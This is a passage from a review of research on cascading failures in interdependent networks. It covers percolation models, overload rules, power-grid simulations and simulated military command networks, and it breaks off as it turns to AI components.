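A threshold of exactly 61 per cent exists only in an infinitely large network. If each of a million nodes has a 61 per cent chance of surviving an attack, the share that survives will usually be within 0.05 percentage points of 61. With a thousand nodes, the typical deviation is 1.5 points, and with a hundred it is almost 5. Random differences in wiring add to this variation, and Zhou and colleagues found that each simulated pair of networks has its own threshold. Even with 128,000 nodes, some of Buldyrev and colleagues' simulations just below the theoretical threshold kept a large mutual giant component, while others fell apart completely.

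A platform with a few hundred nodes would therefore have a range of damage in which it might or might not collapse. The average over many simulated attacks would slope smoothly across that range, although each attack would end near one of two extremes. Battiston, Frasca and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamical processes and emergent behaviors in multiplex networks*, call neglecting this variation a serious shortcoming in assessing risk, because the real networks studied this way are generally small.

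### Why hubs stop helping

Hubs protect a single network against accidents, but they can make a pair of interdependent networks more fragile. Buldyrev and colleagues compared pairs of networks that averaged four links per node and found that the more unequally the links were distributed, the sooner the pair collapsed. Each hub depends on a partner in the other network. If partners are assigned at random, a hub's partner will usually be one of the many nodes with one or two links. Losing a neighbour or two isolates that partner, and the hub fails with it. An example in a command platform would be a headquarters that is in touch with fifty units but runs on a server with a single cable.

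The weakness comes from pairing nodes that have different numbers of links. *Interdependent networks with correlated degrees of mutually dependent nodes* (Buldyrev, Shere and Cwilich, 2010) covers networks in which each node's partner has the same number of links. For random networks with an average of three links per node, this matching lowers the share of nodes that must survive an attack to prevent collapse from 82 per cent to 65. For scale-free networks with the same average, the estimated threshold is about 35 per cent. If every node has exactly three links, partners already match, so the threshold stays at 76 per cent. When partners match, an uneven distribution of links makes the networks more robust, as it does in a single network.

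Real networks probably lie somewhere between the two cases. *Inter-similarity between coupled networks* (Parshani, Rozenblat and colleagues, 2010) matched the world's ports with nearby airports in 992 pairs and found that busy ports tend to have busy airports. The correlation was only 0.2, where 1 is a perfect match. Even so, the two networks withstood more random failures than they did when partners were drawn at random, and they declined gradually. The networks were so dense that the researchers had to assume a port or airport stops working once it loses 75 per cent of its traffic, so the size of the effect depends partly on that choice.

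How two networks break up also depends on how many links they share, meaning how many pairs of nodes are linked in both. If the two networks had exactly the same links, they would break up like a single network. Battiston and colleagues report that real pairs, such as the different types of connection between a worm's nerve cells, generally break up smoothly under random loss because their shared links hold them together. If neighbouring units on a platform also had neighbouring servers, its two networks would share many links, and the random model, which predicts sudden collapse, would probably overstate the platform's risk.

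## How partial dependence, attack choice and distance change the collapse

In Buldyrev and colleagues' model, every node needs a partner in the other network, damage is random, and nodes have no position on a map. Command platforms differ on all three counts because some units can work without a server, an enemy picks targets, and most radios reach only nearby units. Partial dependence makes a sudden collapse less likely in random networks, but placing the same networks on a map can bring it back.

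### When only some nodes depend on the other network

Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin (2010), in *Interdependent networks*, let a share q_A of the nodes in network A depend on a node in network B, and a share q_B of B's nodes depend on a node in A. An attack leaves a random share p of A's nodes. With g defined as for full dependence, two equations hold together when the cascade ends:

x_A = p × [1 − q_A × (1 − g_B(x_B))]
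x_B = 1 − q_B × [1 − p × g_A(x_A)]

As before, x_A and x_B are the shares that an equivalent single attack on each network would leave. A node in A counts towards x_A if it survives the attack and either has no partner or has one that is still in B's giant component. A dependent node in B counts towards x_B only if its partner survived the attack and is still in A's giant component. The share still working at the end is x_A × g_A(x_A) in A and x_B × g_B(x_B) in B. If q_A and q_B are both 1, the equations reduce to those for full dependence.

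The simulations used two random networks of 800,000 nodes with an average of 2.5 links per node. With q_A at 0.7 and q_B at 0.6, the equations give a collapse threshold of about 74.7 per cent of A's nodes surviving the attack. Just above it, 21 per cent of A and 33 per cent of B still work. At 74.55 per cent, the value in the simulation, nothing is left of either network after the cascade. With q_A at 0.2 and q_B at 0.75, B shrinks smoothly and disappears when about 60.7 per cent of A's nodes survive the attack, while 16 per cent of A's nodes stay connected. Failures still pass back and forth between the networks, but a small additional loss never destroys a large working group.

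The two kinds of collapse meet at a critical point, where the size of the jump falls to zero. Parshani and colleagues liken it to the critical point of a liquid, which boils with a jump in density at ordinary pressure but turns into gas smoothly at very high pressure. The share of independent nodes corresponds to the pressure. When all of B depends on A and both networks average k links per node, the critical value of q_A is z − 2, or 0.208, where z = 2.208 solves z × exp(z) = exp(3). The threshold at that point is p = z/(k(z − 1)), or about 1.83/k.

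This case fits a platform in which every field unit needs a server, few servers need a field unit, and the attack falls on the servers. In an example where both networks average four links per node and no server depends on the field, the field network shrinks gradually and disappears when about 40 per cent of the servers survive. If 21 per cent of the servers depend on field units, the field network still shrinks gradually but disappears at 46 per cent. If all of them do, both networks collapse suddenly at 61 per cent. Placing the servers in a distant data centre that needs nothing from the field removes the sudden collapse, but the field units still fail when too few servers survive.

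Bashan, Berezin and colleagues (2012), in *The extreme vulnerability of interdependent spatially embedded networks*, treat the symmetric case, in which the same share q of each network depends on the other and the attack hits both. For random networks the critical value is

q = 1 − (√(2k + 1) − 1)/k

This gives a threshold of 0.5 for an average of four links per node and 0.64 for ten, so denser networks can tolerate more dependence before the collapse turns sudden. The table follows from their equations for an average of four links per node.

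| Share of nodes that depend on the other network | Share of each network that must survive | Share still working just before the collapse |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0 (gradual) |
| 25% | 33% | 0 (gradual) |
| 50% | 50% | 0 (gradual) |
| 60% | 59% | 10% |
| 80% | 71% | 23% |
| 100% | 78% | 31% |

The last threshold is 78 per cent instead of the earlier 61 because the attack now hits both networks. A pair of partners survives only if both do, so when 78 per cent of each network survives, about 61 per cent of the pairs remain intact (0.78 squared). Halving the dependence removes the sudden drop, but the networks still need twice as many survivors as they would on their own.

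All these figures assume that dependent nodes come in pairs. If a drone needs a server, that server may need the same drone but no other. Real dependencies can form chains, for example when a drone needs a server that needs a power controller, which in turn needs a second server. Bashan and colleagues found that such chains make little difference while q is small, because they stay short. As q approaches 1, the chains grow as long as the system and the threshold rises to 100 per cent, so almost any loss can bring down both networks.

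### Choosing which nodes to hit

Huang, Gao and colleagues (2010), in *Robustness of interdependent networks under targeted attack*, gave each node a chance of being hit that depends on its number of links. One parameter varies the attack from hubs first, through purely random, to hubs last, which represents a defender protecting the hubs. They convert each attack into an equivalent random one by working out how many links the surviving nodes have, and then constructing an imaginary network that would look the same after randomly losing an equal share of its nodes. Only the first stage of the cascade differs from the random case, so the same recursion can run on the imaginary network.

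Protecting hubs helps much less in interdependent networks than in a single network. If a scale-free network with an average of four links per node loses its nodes strictly in order, from the fewest links to the most, its collapse threshold is zero when it stands alone. Two such networks that depend on each other collapse once about 46 per cent of the nodes in the attacked network are left, because hubs in the other network still fail when their partners with few links fail.

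Random networks have no large hubs, and choosing targets by their links makes less difference there. With four links per node and an attack on both networks, the threshold rises from 78 per cent under random loss to 82 per cent when a node's chance of being hit is proportional to its number of links. (The preprint's last formula gives 81 per cent, because it omits a square that its earlier equations require.)

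An attacker could also choose nodes by their dependencies. *Dependency-based targeted attacks in interdependent networks* (Zhou and Bashan, 2019) reports simulations of pairs of random networks with 300,000 nodes each and four links per node, in which a share q of each network depended on the other. The simulations compared attacks of equal size that hit dependent nodes first, hit them last, or ignored dependency.

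Hitting dependent nodes first always does more damage at the start, because each loss also stops a node in the other network. When q was above about 0.79, it also did more damage in the end. Below that value, the attacked network held out longer than under random loss, because each dependent node lost takes a dependency link with it and leaves the cascade fewer ways to spread later. An attack that removes every dependent node causes a large immediate loss, but no further failures pass between the networks. Attacks that avoid dependent nodes do less early damage but leave the survivors more tightly coupled, and at moderate q the cascade that follows can destroy everything. A test that stops at the first round of losses could therefore rank two attacks in the wrong order.

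### Networks laid out on a map

Bashan and colleagues modelled a network with short links as a square grid with four links per node. A single grid breaks up gradually, at a threshold of 59.3 per cent of its nodes remaining. When every node depends on a randomly chosen node in a second grid, the threshold rises to 82.6 per cent. The collapse is sudden at every level of dependence above zero. When half of the nodes are dependent (q = 0.5), random networks with as many links decline smoothly, but the grids still have about half of their nodes connected when they collapse.

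The reason lies in how strongly losses feed back. In the symmetric case,

x = p(1 − q) + p² × q × g(x)

Suppose a few more failures lower x slightly. Then g(x) falls too, which lowers x again by p² × q × g′(x) times the first amount, where g′ is the slope of g. Each round of failures is smaller than the last if this factor is below 1 and larger if it is above 1. In a random network the slope at the threshold is 2k, so a small enough q keeps the factor below 1 until the large group has shrunk to nothing. In a grid the slope becomes infinite at the threshold, because long, thin strands hold the last large group together and losing a few nodes can detach whole districts. The factor therefore passes 1 while a large group is still working, however small q is.

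A single grid already declines very steeply near its threshold. Weak coupling turns that decline into a jump, but it does not make a safe network fragile.

Bashan and colleagues also joined several outer grids to one central grid, which depended on all of them. A central data platform that serves several regional networks has a similar structure. The central grid collapsed suddenly for any q. If there were few outer grids, they collapsed with it. If there were many, the centre failed while they were still in fairly good condition. The outer grids then lost some nodes at once but kept working, and failed gradually if the damage continued. With q at 0.2, an outer grid without its centre keeps working until only about 74 per cent of its nodes remain.

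### How far dependency links reach

It is an extreme assumption that partners can be anywhere on the map, since a unit may depend on a server in its own vehicle or at a nearby headquarters. In *Cascading Failures in Interdependent Lattice Networks*, Li, Bashan and colleagues (2012) limited how far apart partners on two grids could be, measured in grid spacings (the gap between neighbouring nodes). They attacked only one of the grids.

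With a reach of zero, each node's partner sits at the same spot in the other grid, so the two grids break up in the same places, no failure returns to the first grid, and the threshold stays at 59.3 per cent. As the reach grows to about eight spacings, the threshold climbs to 73.8 per cent, but the collapse remains gradual. Beyond eight spacings the collapse is sudden, and the threshold slowly falls to 68.3 per cent for unlimited reach. This is 0.826 squared, the same threshold that Bashan and colleagues found when both grids were hit. The pair is therefore weakest when dependency links can reach about eight spacings, much less than the width of the map.

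This happens because a hole in the grid can grow. Random damage is always heavier in some places than in others, and where it is heavy enough, a patch of one grid fails. If partners are very close, the failures that follow land mostly inside the same patch, where little is left to destroy. If partners can be anywhere, the failures spread thinly over the whole map. With an intermediate reach, they land just outside the hole. Along a straight edge, about half of the nodes there lose their partners. Even with no other damage, the half that remains is below the 59.3 per cent that a grid needs to stay connected. The strip along the edge breaks up, its failures damage the next strip, and the hole spreads across the map. The strip must also be wide enough for clusters to break off, so the hole can stop growing when the reach is short. Li and colleagues found that when the reach exceeded about 38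 spacings, damage starting from a straight gap spread through an otherwise intact grid.

An enemy can create such a hole directly by striking or jamming one area. In *Spatially localized attacks on interdependent networks*, Berezin, Bashan and colleagues (2013) removed a round patch from one of two thinned grids and followed the cascade. They found three kinds of system, depending on the number of links per node and the reach of the dependency links. Stable systems confined the damage however large the patch was, and unstable ones collapsed without any patch. The third kind can look healthy, but while a patch below a critical size barely grew, a larger one spread until nothing worked.

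The critical size of a damaged patch does not depend on how large the network is. A patch that can destroy a network of a thousand nodes could also destroy one of a million with the same density and reach. A random attack, by contrast, must destroy a fixed share of all nodes, so a larger network takes more hits to bring down.

In these grids, every node still has its own partner. If hundreds of units instead all use one distant data centre, any loss of it hits them all at the same moment, without a front of failures having to spread across the map.

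### Where the sudden collapse disappears again

*Are Percolation Transitions always Sharpened by Making Networks Interdependent? (2011)* found that coupling two networks does not generally make their break-up more abrupt. It also pointed out that real transport and telephone networks may behave more like grids than like random networks. Its finding conflicts with the result that any dependence makes grids collapse suddenly because the distance between partner nodes differs. Two grids decline gradually when each node depends on a node at the same spot or close by in the other grid, and suddenly when partners are far apart.

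The length of the links within each network also matters. Sharabi, Bashan and colleagues (2026), in *Percolation on interdependent one-dimensional long-range networks*, placed nodes in two rows, with partners at the same position, and let the chance of a link fall with distance. The two networks collapsed suddenly when the chance fell slowly, so that many links were long, and gradually when it fell faster and most links were short. When partners were drawn at random, the collapse was sudden in every case. A platform that adds many satellite links, which are long, gains routes around local damage, but if its servers and units depend on each other, it may also begin to fail suddenly rather than gradually.

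Links that both networks share make the pair break up more like a single network. Radicchi (2015), in *Percolation in real interdependent networks*, finds that the collapse is gradual if the shared links dominate. *Explosive transitions in complex networks' structure and dynamics* (2016) reports that it is otherwise abrupt, even in small networks. That review lists the air routes between major US airports among the real systems whose shared links seem to prevent a catastrophic break-up. Sharing links has a drawback on a command platform, because one strike on a hilltop could cut both the radio links and the server links that run through it.

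### What the superconductor experiments add

In the two films that Bonamassa and colleagues coupled by heat, the current also acts something like a coupling strength. A failed junction gives off more heat when more current flows through it, so raising the current strengthens the dependence. At weak currents each film changed gradually, almost as if it were alone. At moderate currents the weaker film changed gradually part of the way and then jumped. At strong currents the gradual change disappeared and both films jumped together. This order matches the theory of partial dependence, although only the strength of the junctions' influence changed, while the number of coupled junctions stayed the same.

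A later experiment showed that a single network can also collapse abruptly. In *From Interdependent Networks to Two-Interactions Physical Systems* (2025), Sallem, Yadid and colleagues drove a strong current through a single film, in which heat from one junction can reach others in the same layer. The film switched abruptly after a plateau like the one in paired films. To test whether heat was the cause, they made two identical films, one on silicon and one on glass, which carries heat away tens of thousands of times less well. At 1 microampere both films changed gradually. At 100 microamperes only the film on glass jumped, and at 170 microamperes both did. The resistance near the jump followed the same square-root law as the share of working nodes in the network model. The sudden collapse therefore comes from the combination of connectivity and dependency, which can also occur inside a single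 platform.

*Multilayer network science (2025)* treats the paired films as confirming the abrupt collapse that the theory predicts. That is fair for the mechanism, because the films contain uneven junctions and imprecise influences that equations usually leave out, and the abrupt collapse disappears when the experimenter weakens the coupling. Gross, Bonamassa and Havlin (2023) point out in *Dynamics of cascades in spatial interdependent networks* that nobody can run such a test on working infrastructure.

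The films don't provide numerical estimates for a command platform, because every junction in a film obeys the same physics and responds to heat almost at once. A film has no equivalent of a crew switching to a whiteboard map, staff rerouting traffic, or an enemy changing frequency.

In the films, a dependence can also weaken as it spreads, which the network model does not allow. Yadid, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *The role of dependency range in thermally coupled superconducting networks*, calibrated a simulation to the experiments and varied how far the heat travelled. As this range grew, the simulated films went from gradual change to a spreading patch to a collapse everywhere at once, as the grids of Li and colleagues did. The films were again most sensitive at an intermediate range when they cooled from the normal state into the superconducting one.

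In the grids, unlimited reach makes the pair more fragile, raising the threshold from 59.3 to 68.3 per cent. When two coupled films warmed up, however, they stayed superconducting at higher temperatures with a very long reach than with none. The results differ because a fixed amount of heat warms each place less when it spreads over more of them, whereas a dependency link in the model stops its node completely, whatever its length. Heat that stays local also reaches junctions already under strain, because current from a failed junction shifts onto its neighbours. The gain in stability was small, and Yadid and colleagues call it an "existence result" for one set-up, which laboratory experiments have yet to test.

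Command platforms could contain both kinds of dependence. If only one server can process a drone's video, losing that server makes the drone useless, as in the grids. If a hundred servers share the work for all drones, each drone loses about a hundredth of its processing when one server fails, which may be too little to start a cascade.

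## Simulations of power grids and of military command networks

Percolation models track which nodes are still connected but not how much work each node does. In an overload model, every node has a load, such as the messages it passes on, and a limit on that load. When a node fails, its load moves to other nodes, and any that exceed their limits also fail. Researchers have built overload models of power grids and military command networks.

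### How an overload spreads

Adilson Motter and Ying-Cheng Lai published the best-known rule in 2002. As Valdez and colleagues describe it, a node's load is the number of shortest routes that run through it, and its capacity is a fixed multiple of the load it starts with:

capacity = (1 + α) × initial load

The tolerance α is a node's spare capacity, so a node with α = 0.4 can carry 40 per cent more than its initial load. When a node fails, traffic switches to the shortest remaining routes. Any node that is now over capacity also fails, and the process repeats until no node is overloaded.

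Suppose four radio stations, A, B, C and D, stand in a ring, and neighbours talk directly. A and C exchange 20 messages a minute, as do B and D, and each pair sends half its messages each way around the ring. Each station therefore relays 10 messages a minute for others. If A fails, all the traffic between B and D has to go through C, whose load doubles to 20. Unless C has 100 per cent spare capacity, it fails too, and B and D lose contact although both still work.

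Many models use a simpler rule that moves a failed node's load to its neighbours. In the ring, B and D would each take over five of A's ten messages and carry 15. With 40 per cent spare capacity, their limit is 14, so both fail. Their 30 messages then go to C, which also fails.

| Spare capacity | Load goes to the neighbours | Load takes the shortest remaining route |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | all four stations fail | A and C fail, and B and D lose contact |
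| 50% | only A fails | A and C fail, and B and D lose contact |
| 100% | only A fails | only A fails |

When the same network suffers the same loss, its spare capacity determines which of the two rules for where the load goes leads to more damage. A simulation of overload is therefore reliable only if its rule is realistic.

Valdez and colleagues report that, in networks with hubs, the random failure of one node usually starts no cascade under the Motter-Lai rule, but the failure of the most heavily loaded node can greatly shrink the working network. If an attack removes a large share of the nodes at once, the network collapses suddenly when nodes have little spare capacity and declines gradually when they have a lot. In networks whose nodes have physical locations, overloads spread from a damaged area at a nearly constant speed, which is higher when there is less spare capacity.

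The order of failures also matters, unlike in percolation. Valdez and colleagues use this to explain why grid models differ in the blackout sizes they produce. Models that remove one overloaded line at a time, recalculating the currents each time, produce blackouts of all sizes, with large ones rare. Models that remove every overloaded line at once tend to produce either small blackouts or very large ones. Timing would matter in a command platform too, but an overloaded server usually slows down before it stops. Messages wait in a queue, so the first sign of overload may be stale data.

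### Where connectivity misleads

Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010), in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, tested how well connectivity predicts the size of a blackout. They used data on 40 areas of the grid in eastern North America, with between 336 and 1,473 nodes each, and a standard test grid of 300 nodes. They removed up to ten nodes from each and measured the damage by the average length of the routes between nodes, the connectivity loss (the share of generators that the average node could no longer reach), and the demand that went unmet in a simulated blackout.

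The blackout model follows the physics of electricity. After a failure, the current spreads over the remaining lines, and relays disconnect lines that stay overloaded for five seconds. If the grid splits, each part adjusts its generators and cuts off customers when supply falls short. Current doesn't simply pass to the nearest nodes. In an example from Hines and colleagues, the power that had flowed through a failed node shifts to a separate route, and one of the failed node's neighbours ends up carrying nothing.

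On average, all three measures showed that targeted attacks do more harm than random failures, but in individual simulations they often gave conflicting results. The correlation between connectivity loss and blackout size was 0.48 over all simulations, so connectivity loss accounted for less than a quarter of the variation in blackout size. The correlation was 0.62 for attacks that removed the nodes with the most links, 0.21 for random failures, and 0.14 for attacks that removed the nodes that lay on the largest number of shortest routes. Connectivity loss roughly predicted the smallest blackout that could follow, but many disturbances with a connectivity loss below 10 per cent caused very large blackouts.

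Which attack was worst also depended on the measure. Removing the nodes on the most shortest routes was worst for route length, and removing those with the most links was worst for connectivity loss. In the blackout model, the worst attack removed the nodes that carried the most power. Losing ten of those blacked out 72 per cent of demand on average, compared with 20 per cent for ten random nodes and 5 per cent for the ten that carried the least. Wang and Rong had argued in a 2009 paper that attacks on lightly loaded nodes could cause disproportionately large failures, and the paper attracted attention from government and the press. The 5 per cent figure is evidence against that claim, although the two papers measure load differently.

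*Measuring and evolution analyzing of the reliability in urban public transport* reports a similar gap in a simulation. When a severe targeted attack removed 20 per cent of the key nodes, transport capacity fell by 60 per cent, and it fell 1.8 times as fast as connectivity. Tests of a command platform would be more useful if they measured what it delivers, such as the number of reports that reach a commander in time, rather than the number of units still connected.

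### The few lines behind most large cascades

Hines and colleagues attacked nodes under a single set of operating conditions per area. Yang, Nishikawa and Motter (2017), in *Small vulnerable sets determine large network cascades in power grids*, simulated the whole grid of the United States and southern Canada using 46 snapshots from 2008 to 2013, which covered different seasons and levels of demand. Each event began with the loss of three lines. Other lines then overheated and dropped out one by one, and the researchers recalculated the currents after each loss. They checked the sizes of their simulated cascades against outage records from the Bonneville Power Administration, which runs power lines in the north-western United States.

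Some lines failed by overheating, and others went dead because power no longer reached them. Dead lines were almost four times as common, but they were a consequence of the overheated ones. Across all the simulations, about 11 per cent of the grid's lines overheated at least once. A fifth of those, about 2 per cent of all lines, accounted for 85 per cent of the overheating failures. Under any single set of conditions, well under 1 per cent of lines were at risk. In Texas, the average was 48 out of about 7,600.

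The lines at risk were mostly in the well-connected core of the grid, where many routes run in parallel and a failure on one pushes current onto the others. Lines on branches that join the grid at a single point almost never overheated, because no rerouted current passes through them. The extra links that keep a network connected in a percolation model can therefore also spread an overload.

Large cascades, which Yang and colleagues defined as those that cut at least 300 megawatts, tended to start with failures close to one another and to the lines at risk. The average cascade was ten to a hundred times larger in some snapshots of grid conditions than in others, so the same three failures could do nothing on one day and black out a region on another. The researchers warn that strengthening the lines at risk, the obvious remedy, could create new weak lines elsewhere.

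*Vulnerability and co-susceptibility determine the size of network cascades* (Yang, Nishikawa and Motter, 2017) simulated 5,000 cascades on each of 24 snapshots of the Texas grid and identified 171 groups of lines that tended to fail together. The variance in the number of failures per cascade was between 1.18 and about 40 times what it would have been if lines failed independently. A statistical model that used only these groups and each line's chance of failing reproduced the spread of cascade sizes in 21 of the 24 snapshots. It did worst when demand was very high.

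A similar study of a command platform would need records of which servers, relays and data feeds slow down or fail together, on both busy and quiet days. An operator could collect these records without an enemy attack.

### Whether coupling helps or harms

In the percolation models of interdependent networks, coupling can only do harm, because only failure passes between the networks. Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2014), in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency*, pointed out that operators connect grids to communications networks to send measurements one way and commands the other, which a control centre can use to stop a cascade.

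One simulation coupled a model of the Polish grid, with 2,383 nodes, to a communications network with almost the same layout. A share q of the grid's nodes depended on their counterparts in the communications network. Random failures then removed some of the grid's nodes, with 1,000 trials for each estimate. In a version of the model by Buldyrev and colleagues, robustness fell steadily as q rose, so the grid was most robust with no coupling.

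Korkali and colleagues compared this with three models that included the flow of power. In all three, a control centre collected measurements once a minute from every node it could reach, and worked out the smallest cuts in supply and demand that would relieve the overloaded lines. The models differed in how a failure could cross from one network to the other:

- In the "ideal" model, communications nodes had reliable batteries and kept working when the grid failed.
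- In the "non-ideal" model, a communications node could lose power. Its chance of failing equalled the share of local demand that the grid had cut off.
- In the "vulnerable" model, generators and customers at a node also dropped out as soon as its communications node failed.

When 5 per cent of nodes failed at the start, more coupling made the grid more robust in the ideal and non-ideal models, and full coupling was best. Even a communications network that sometimes lost power was better than none. Coupling did harm only in the vulnerable model, and the harm was small when measured by the average share of demand still served. The researchers regard that model as unrealistic because industry standards aim to prevent the failures it assumes.

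In *Mitigating Cascading Failures in Interdependent Power Grids and Communication Networks*, Parandehgheibi, Modiano and Hay (2014) assume that a power node fails when it loses its communications node. They consider this realistic for a grid under stress, because a generator that loses contact with its controller can adjust its output only within a small range, and large swings will make its own protection shut it down. They simulated random networks with 500 nodes each and an average of four links per node. A simple policy of cutting demand to relieve overloaded lines could not cope with damage to more than 10 per cent of the network. The cuts also took power from the communications nodes that controlled the generators, and the generators then failed.

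They then designed a policy that first identifies the nodes it cannot save, then keeps every other communications node powered while it reduces the load on the lines. The policy came close to the best possible result in many scenarios. In their simulation of the simple policy, the communications network needed one ten-thousandth of the grid's total load, so the operators' control depended on a tiny share of the grid's power.

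Both groups agree that coupling can stop a cascade, and that it becomes dangerous when equipment stops working because it has lost its control link. So a drone or gun crew that keeps working after it loses contact benefits from the connection at little risk, while one that stops at once is like the power nodes in Parandehgheibi and colleagues' model. Korkali and colleagues' result has limits for the military case, because they tested only random failures and their control centre received accurate measurements and always calculated the best response. An attacker who could feed it false measurements might use the same control link to cause damage.

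Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht (2012) found that some coupling between two networks is better than none or a lot. In their sandpile model, load builds up on each node until the node sheds it onto its neighbours, which may then shed theirs. A few links between the networks let each pass some of its overflow to the other, which makes large cascades rarer. Many links give cascades in one network more ways into the other, and the added capacity lets the system take on more load, which leads to larger cascades.

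Korkali and colleagues found no such optimum. In each of their models the best value of q was either 0 or 1, probably because the links between networks carry measurements and commands in the grid models but load in the sandpile. A command platform would have both kinds of link. Regional networks that take over each other's data processing resemble the sandpile, and a warning from one unit to another resembles the control link in the grid models. The optimal amount of one kind of link therefore can't be inferred from the optimal amount of the other.

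### Is a disconnected node dead?

The main objection to percolation models is that they count a node as failed once it is cut off from the largest group of connected nodes, although an isolated part of a power grid or an isolated military unit can often keep working.

The assumption matters most where the theory predicts total collapse. In a random network with an average of four links per node, the giant component disappears once three quarters of the nodes are lost. By the standard formula for group sizes in such a network, 37 per cent of the survivors are then alone, 14 per cent are in pairs, and about half are in groups of three or more. A percolation model counts all these survivors as lost. Whether that is right depends on who is in each group. A scout, a gun crew and the relay between them could keep fighting, but three relays could not.

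Valdez and colleagues, some of whom developed the theory, reply that these models show which mechanisms can make a system collapse but do not predict what a particular system will do. An engineering model of a real system needs so many parameters that it is hard to tell which ones caused the result. They also point out that researchers have relaxed the assumption. In one version, a node survives in any group with at least a minimum number of members. When that minimum is small, the collapse tends to be gradual, and when it is one, so that every node can work alone, the pair of networks behaves like a single network. Sudden collapse therefore requires both dependency links and nodes that stop working when their group becomes too small.

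The reply is a reasonable defence of the theory, and simple models do get some things right. Korkali and colleagues compared five network layouts in a model where failure spreads from neighbour to neighbour and in a power-flow model. The layouts ranked in nearly the same order of robustness to random failure in both models, with hub networks the most robust and the Polish grid and a square grid the least. But using the theory to judge a real platform requires knowing how small a group can be and still do its job, which depends on equipment, training and orders as much as on the network.

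### An air-defence network under attack

Most of the published command network simulations described here come from Chinese universities and military academies. They use dependency links and overload rules from network science, and measure the result partly by whether sensors, commanders and weapons can still work together.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Interlayer Coupling Strategy for Two-Layer Interdependent Command-and-Control Networks*, modelled an air-defence system with 580 nodes. One layer held 150 sensors and 270 weapons. The other held 160 command posts, arranged as a tree in which a post typically commands three others. They proposed a method for choosing which command post each sensor or weapon should depend on. It favours pairs of nodes that both lie on many possible message routes, including indirect ones, and that have compatible capabilities. They compared it with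 seven other methods, including random assignment, and averaged each result over 200 runs.

| Type of attack | Measure | Random assignment | Chen and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted | nodes surviving | 47% | 59% |
| Targeted | working chains from sensor to weapon | 17% | 20% |
| Random | nodes surviving | 38% | 57% |
| Random | working chains from sensor to weapon | 27% | 32% |

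The paper's headline figure is a 50 per cent improvement in node survival under random attack, from 38 to 57 per cent. Chains matter more to an air-defence commander. Each chain needs a sensor, a command post and a weapon that all survive and can reach one another, so chains disappear faster than nodes. The gain in surviving chains was between two and five percentage points. Under targeted attack, an older method by Chen and others kept slightly more chains than the new one.

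Wiring within the layers also affected how soon the networks collapsed. Under targeted attack, the share of surviving nodes fell in steps, with a steep drop after every few dozen removals. The networks collapsed after losing between 120 and 180 nodes, or 21 to 31 per cent. Those whose sensors and weapons were linked through hubs collapsed first.

The study's results probably make its method look better than it is, because Chen and colleagues tried several values for a parameter in their formula, chose the one that gave the highest survival, and then used it in all the comparisons on the same kind of network and attack. A fairer test would set the parameter on one group of networks and compare the methods on another.

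### Backup links, overload and repair

*Robustness of double-layer group-dependent combat network with cascading failure* (Yu, Xiao and Cui, 2022) examines how many backups a unit needs, whereas Chen and colleagues studied where dependency links should go. Its network had 150 functional nodes, which gathered intelligence, processed it, made decisions or attacked, and 100 communications nodes, which carried all traffic between them. Each functional node depended on five communications nodes, but no communications node depended on a functional one. Nodes could also fail through overload.

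The researchers attacked the communications layer, the functional layer or both, removing up to 40 per cent of the nodes either at random or starting with the best-connected. They generated 300 networks for each of three layouts and scored robustness by combining the share of intelligence-to-attack chains left intact with the size of the largest connected group of nodes. Targeted attacks did more harm than random ones. Attacks on the best-connected functional nodes did the most damage in layouts without large hubs, while attacks on the best-connected communications nodes did the most in the layout with hubs.

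Adding capacity to functional nodes made the network more robust, but adding it to communications nodes had almost no effect. When the robustness score first reached zero, meaning the force could no longer fight, the largest connected group of communications nodes was still more than half its original size.

That result depends heavily on one setting. By default, a functional node kept working as long as one of its five communications nodes did. If a random attack destroys 40 per cent of the communications nodes, the chance that it hits all five is about 1 per cent. If a functional node needed all five, more than 90 per cent of functional nodes would stop. When Yu and colleagues varied this setting, robustness fell when nodes could tolerate fewer losses, and above a certain tolerance, further backups brought no gain. The default capacities were also generous, since every node could carry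 at least twice its initial load.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Study on the resilience of command and control networks to cascading failures*, also modelled a command network that depends on a communications network but not the reverse, with several communications nodes supporting each command node. They compared ways of redistributing a failed node's load. The best combined several criteria and made the network 15 to 20 per cent more resilient than traditional methods did. Adding capacity or speeding up repair did not always help.

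*Research on the Robustness of Command and Control Networks under Cascading Failures* (2024), an earlier paper from largely the same group, concentrated on repair. In its simulation, each failed node had a 10 per cent chance of returning to service after a round of attacks, to represent scarce resources. Repairing the most important nodes first restored basic functions sooner than repairing nodes at random. The attacks continued until the whole network had failed, so the simulation can show which repair policy delays collapse the longest, but not whether repair would stop a cascade after a limited attack.

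### How far the command simulations reach

The researchers invented all four of these command networks. They generated the layouts from rules and calculated each node's load from its position in the network, without measuring traffic. Chen and colleagues say that their figures for sensors and weapons do not represent exact equipment, and they name more realistic data as a next step. Yu and colleagues say that they lack data on real combat networks because of secrecy, and that their simulated networks do not change during a battle. Nobody has compared the results with a real command network, whereas Yang and colleagues compared theirs with outage records. The simulations can help a designer choose between two layouts if the same layout is better under other assumptions. They do not estimate how much damage a real platform could take.

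Two other projects come somewhat closer to real systems. In a Naval Postgraduate School report funded by the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, Alderson and colleagues compared hierarchical and distributed command, and tested their resilience measure on artificial networks and on the dependencies between Linux software packages. In their case study of the South Korean power grid, they simulated cascades and identified which organisations mattered most for coordinating the response.

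*Modelling Cascading Failure in Complex CPSS to Inform Resilient Mission Assurance* used a dataset built for US Army training scenarios. Losing any one of the four most important "communications profiles" in the data immediately degraded between 41 and 55 per cent of the network. This happened before any cascade, so it looks more like a common-cause failure. The study also included people as nodes. Leaving them out removed up to 30 per cent of the consequences from the results, because people can pass the effects of a failure between unconnected computer systems.

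Another limitation of the simulations by Chen and Yu and their colleagues, for a study of attacked links, is that they remove nodes rather than links. Yu and colleagues assume that bandwidth and delay stay within acceptable limits, so their model cannot represent a jammed link that delivers half its data or delivers it ten minutes late.

Neither simulation includes an AI model. The nearest equivalent is the group of 40 intelligence-processing nodes in Yu and colleagues' network, each of which either works or has failed. An AI model that has lost half its sensor feeds can keep producing answers, and the nodes that depend on it can keep acting on those answers.

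## Experiments on the AI parts: missing sensors, faulty agents and shared models

When an AI model's input is missing or old, its errors can spread over working links. Researchers have measured this in cars that combine several sensors and in groups of language-model agents that pass messages to each other, and by comparing the mistakes of different models. Almost all of this work is civilian.

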